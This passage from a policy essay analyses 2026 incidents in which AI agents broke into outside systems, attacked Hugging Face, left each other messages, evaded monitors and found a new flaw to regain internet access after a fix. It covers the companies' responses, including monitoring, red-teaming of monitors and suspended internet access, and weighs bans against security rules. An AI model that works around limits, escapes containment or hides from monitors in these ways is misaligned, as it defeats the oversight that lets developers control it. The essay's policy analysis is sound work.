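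Such an audit would examine the company, but mostly by the company's own standards. The auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law, which mainly requires the developer to follow a safety framework that it writes itself. If OpenAI had committed in its framework to monitoring every hacking test, an auditor could have reported that the monitors were off. The auditor might have had little to object to if OpenAI had committed only to monitoring where this seemed useful.

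California could have had annual audits earlier under SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would also have required a means of shutting a model down. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. The law might at least have created a body of auditors by now, though nobody can say whether they would have noticed agents leaving each other messages.

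### What the companies changed

OpenAI's August plan has four parts. Two, containment and incident response, are aimed at the company. They include tighter network protections, regular automated security tests and a more centralised response to incidents. A third, alignment, is aimed at the model and includes changes to its training and more checks of its behaviour.

The fourth part, monitoring, concerns both the model and the company, since it depends on what a model writes in its reasoning and on whether staff keep the system running. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reported that the company now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

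OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs at all when a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research began a three-week test of its monitoring system. They also found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors, according to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). Monitoring every run would probably have caught the agents in July, which discussed their plans openly, but it may not catch a model that has learned to write less.

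Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, as it announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). This would have prevented the false murder tip. It would have done less to prevent the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, because Anthropic already thought the models in those cases had no internet access. A ban on internet access works only if someone checks that the models are offline. The suspension also doesn't change the models themselves. In most of the cases that led to it, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, and customers who give Claude internet access may see the same behaviour.

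On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing of models "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Alerts could help, since several companies made the same mistake with the same outside tester within months. But the Call sets no deadlines, so a company could send an alert too late to be useful and still keep its promise. Google and Meta did not sign, although their models had also broken into other companies' systems.

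### Do people who see an agent want a ban?

It seems natural that people who see AI as an agent would want to ban it, since the safest response to a system with dangerous goals is not to build it. People who see AI as a tool would presumably want ordinary security rules, since they would attribute the danger to weak security, which a company can fix.

Neither step necessarily follows, though. A tool can be too dangerous to make, and people can often live safely with an agent if its owner is careful. Governments have banned asbestos without attributing any goals to it, and they allow people to keep large dogs, which have goals.

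Some commentators who described the models as agents still asked for measures aimed at companies or the wider industry. Bailey sees a "capable, goal-directed agent" that understood its limits and worked around them, yet asks for common standards, better disclosure and more American open models rather than a ban. Wiener and two legislators, from New York and Illinois, warned of models "going rogue" and asked the companies for a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that the Illinois legislator, Daniel Didech, had said in July that governments responded to cars and air travel by building safeguards, neither banning the technology nor leaving it alone.

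Casar supports both kinds of policy. He called for mandatory testing and disclosure in July and introduced the ban in September. OpenAI also combines them. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a built-in way to pause development.

A handful of public statements can't show what legislators or voters in general would do, but the experimental results are consistent with them. Describing an assistant as autonomous made people see much more of a mind in it but hardly changed their support for bans. As in the experts' disagreement, a person's expectations of the next models probably matter more than whether they see a mind in AI. Someone could think of AI as a very complicated machine and still doubt that anyone will be able to contain the next models.

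### What each view can miss

Someone who thinks mainly about the model's behaviour may forget to ask about the company's. The experiments suggest that the public still blames developers when it blames their AI, so the bigger risk is that nobody will look closely at what OpenAI did, rather than that people will forgive it. This can happen without anyone intending to excuse the company. The outside investigators explained in detail how 700 agents came to attack Hugging Face, but they could not ask why staff had let an earlier run continue.

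A ban on future models has a similar weakness. The models in the 2026 incidents already exist, and companies would keep testing and selling many of them. These models would still need closed connections and working monitors.

Someone who thinks mainly about security may expect too much from the next repair. After the takeover of its internal service, OpenAI blocked the route the agents had used and restricted what they could send to the service. The agents still had a use for the internet, so they kept looking for another way to reach it and soon got back online through a separate flaw. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last one.

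Better isolation would still have helped, but developers also need models that stop when they reach a limit, and they have to test whether a model does.

The two kinds of measure therefore depend on each other. Developers can't safely test how a model behaves when it has a chance to break out unless the test environment is secure. A model that respects limits tries to break out less often, so staff have fewer alarms to sort through and a single mistake is less likely to lead to a break-in. The measures still compete for staff and money, and a company may prefer whichever is cheaper.

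A security failure can also change the model. According to OpenAI, the agents that found a new way to pass messages on 8 July came from a research model that had been in training while the earlier message board and internet access were available. OpenAI doesn't say that this taught the model to look for such channels. If it did, closing the connection that was open in May could not undo the damage, and OpenAI would have had to retrain the model as well as repair the service.
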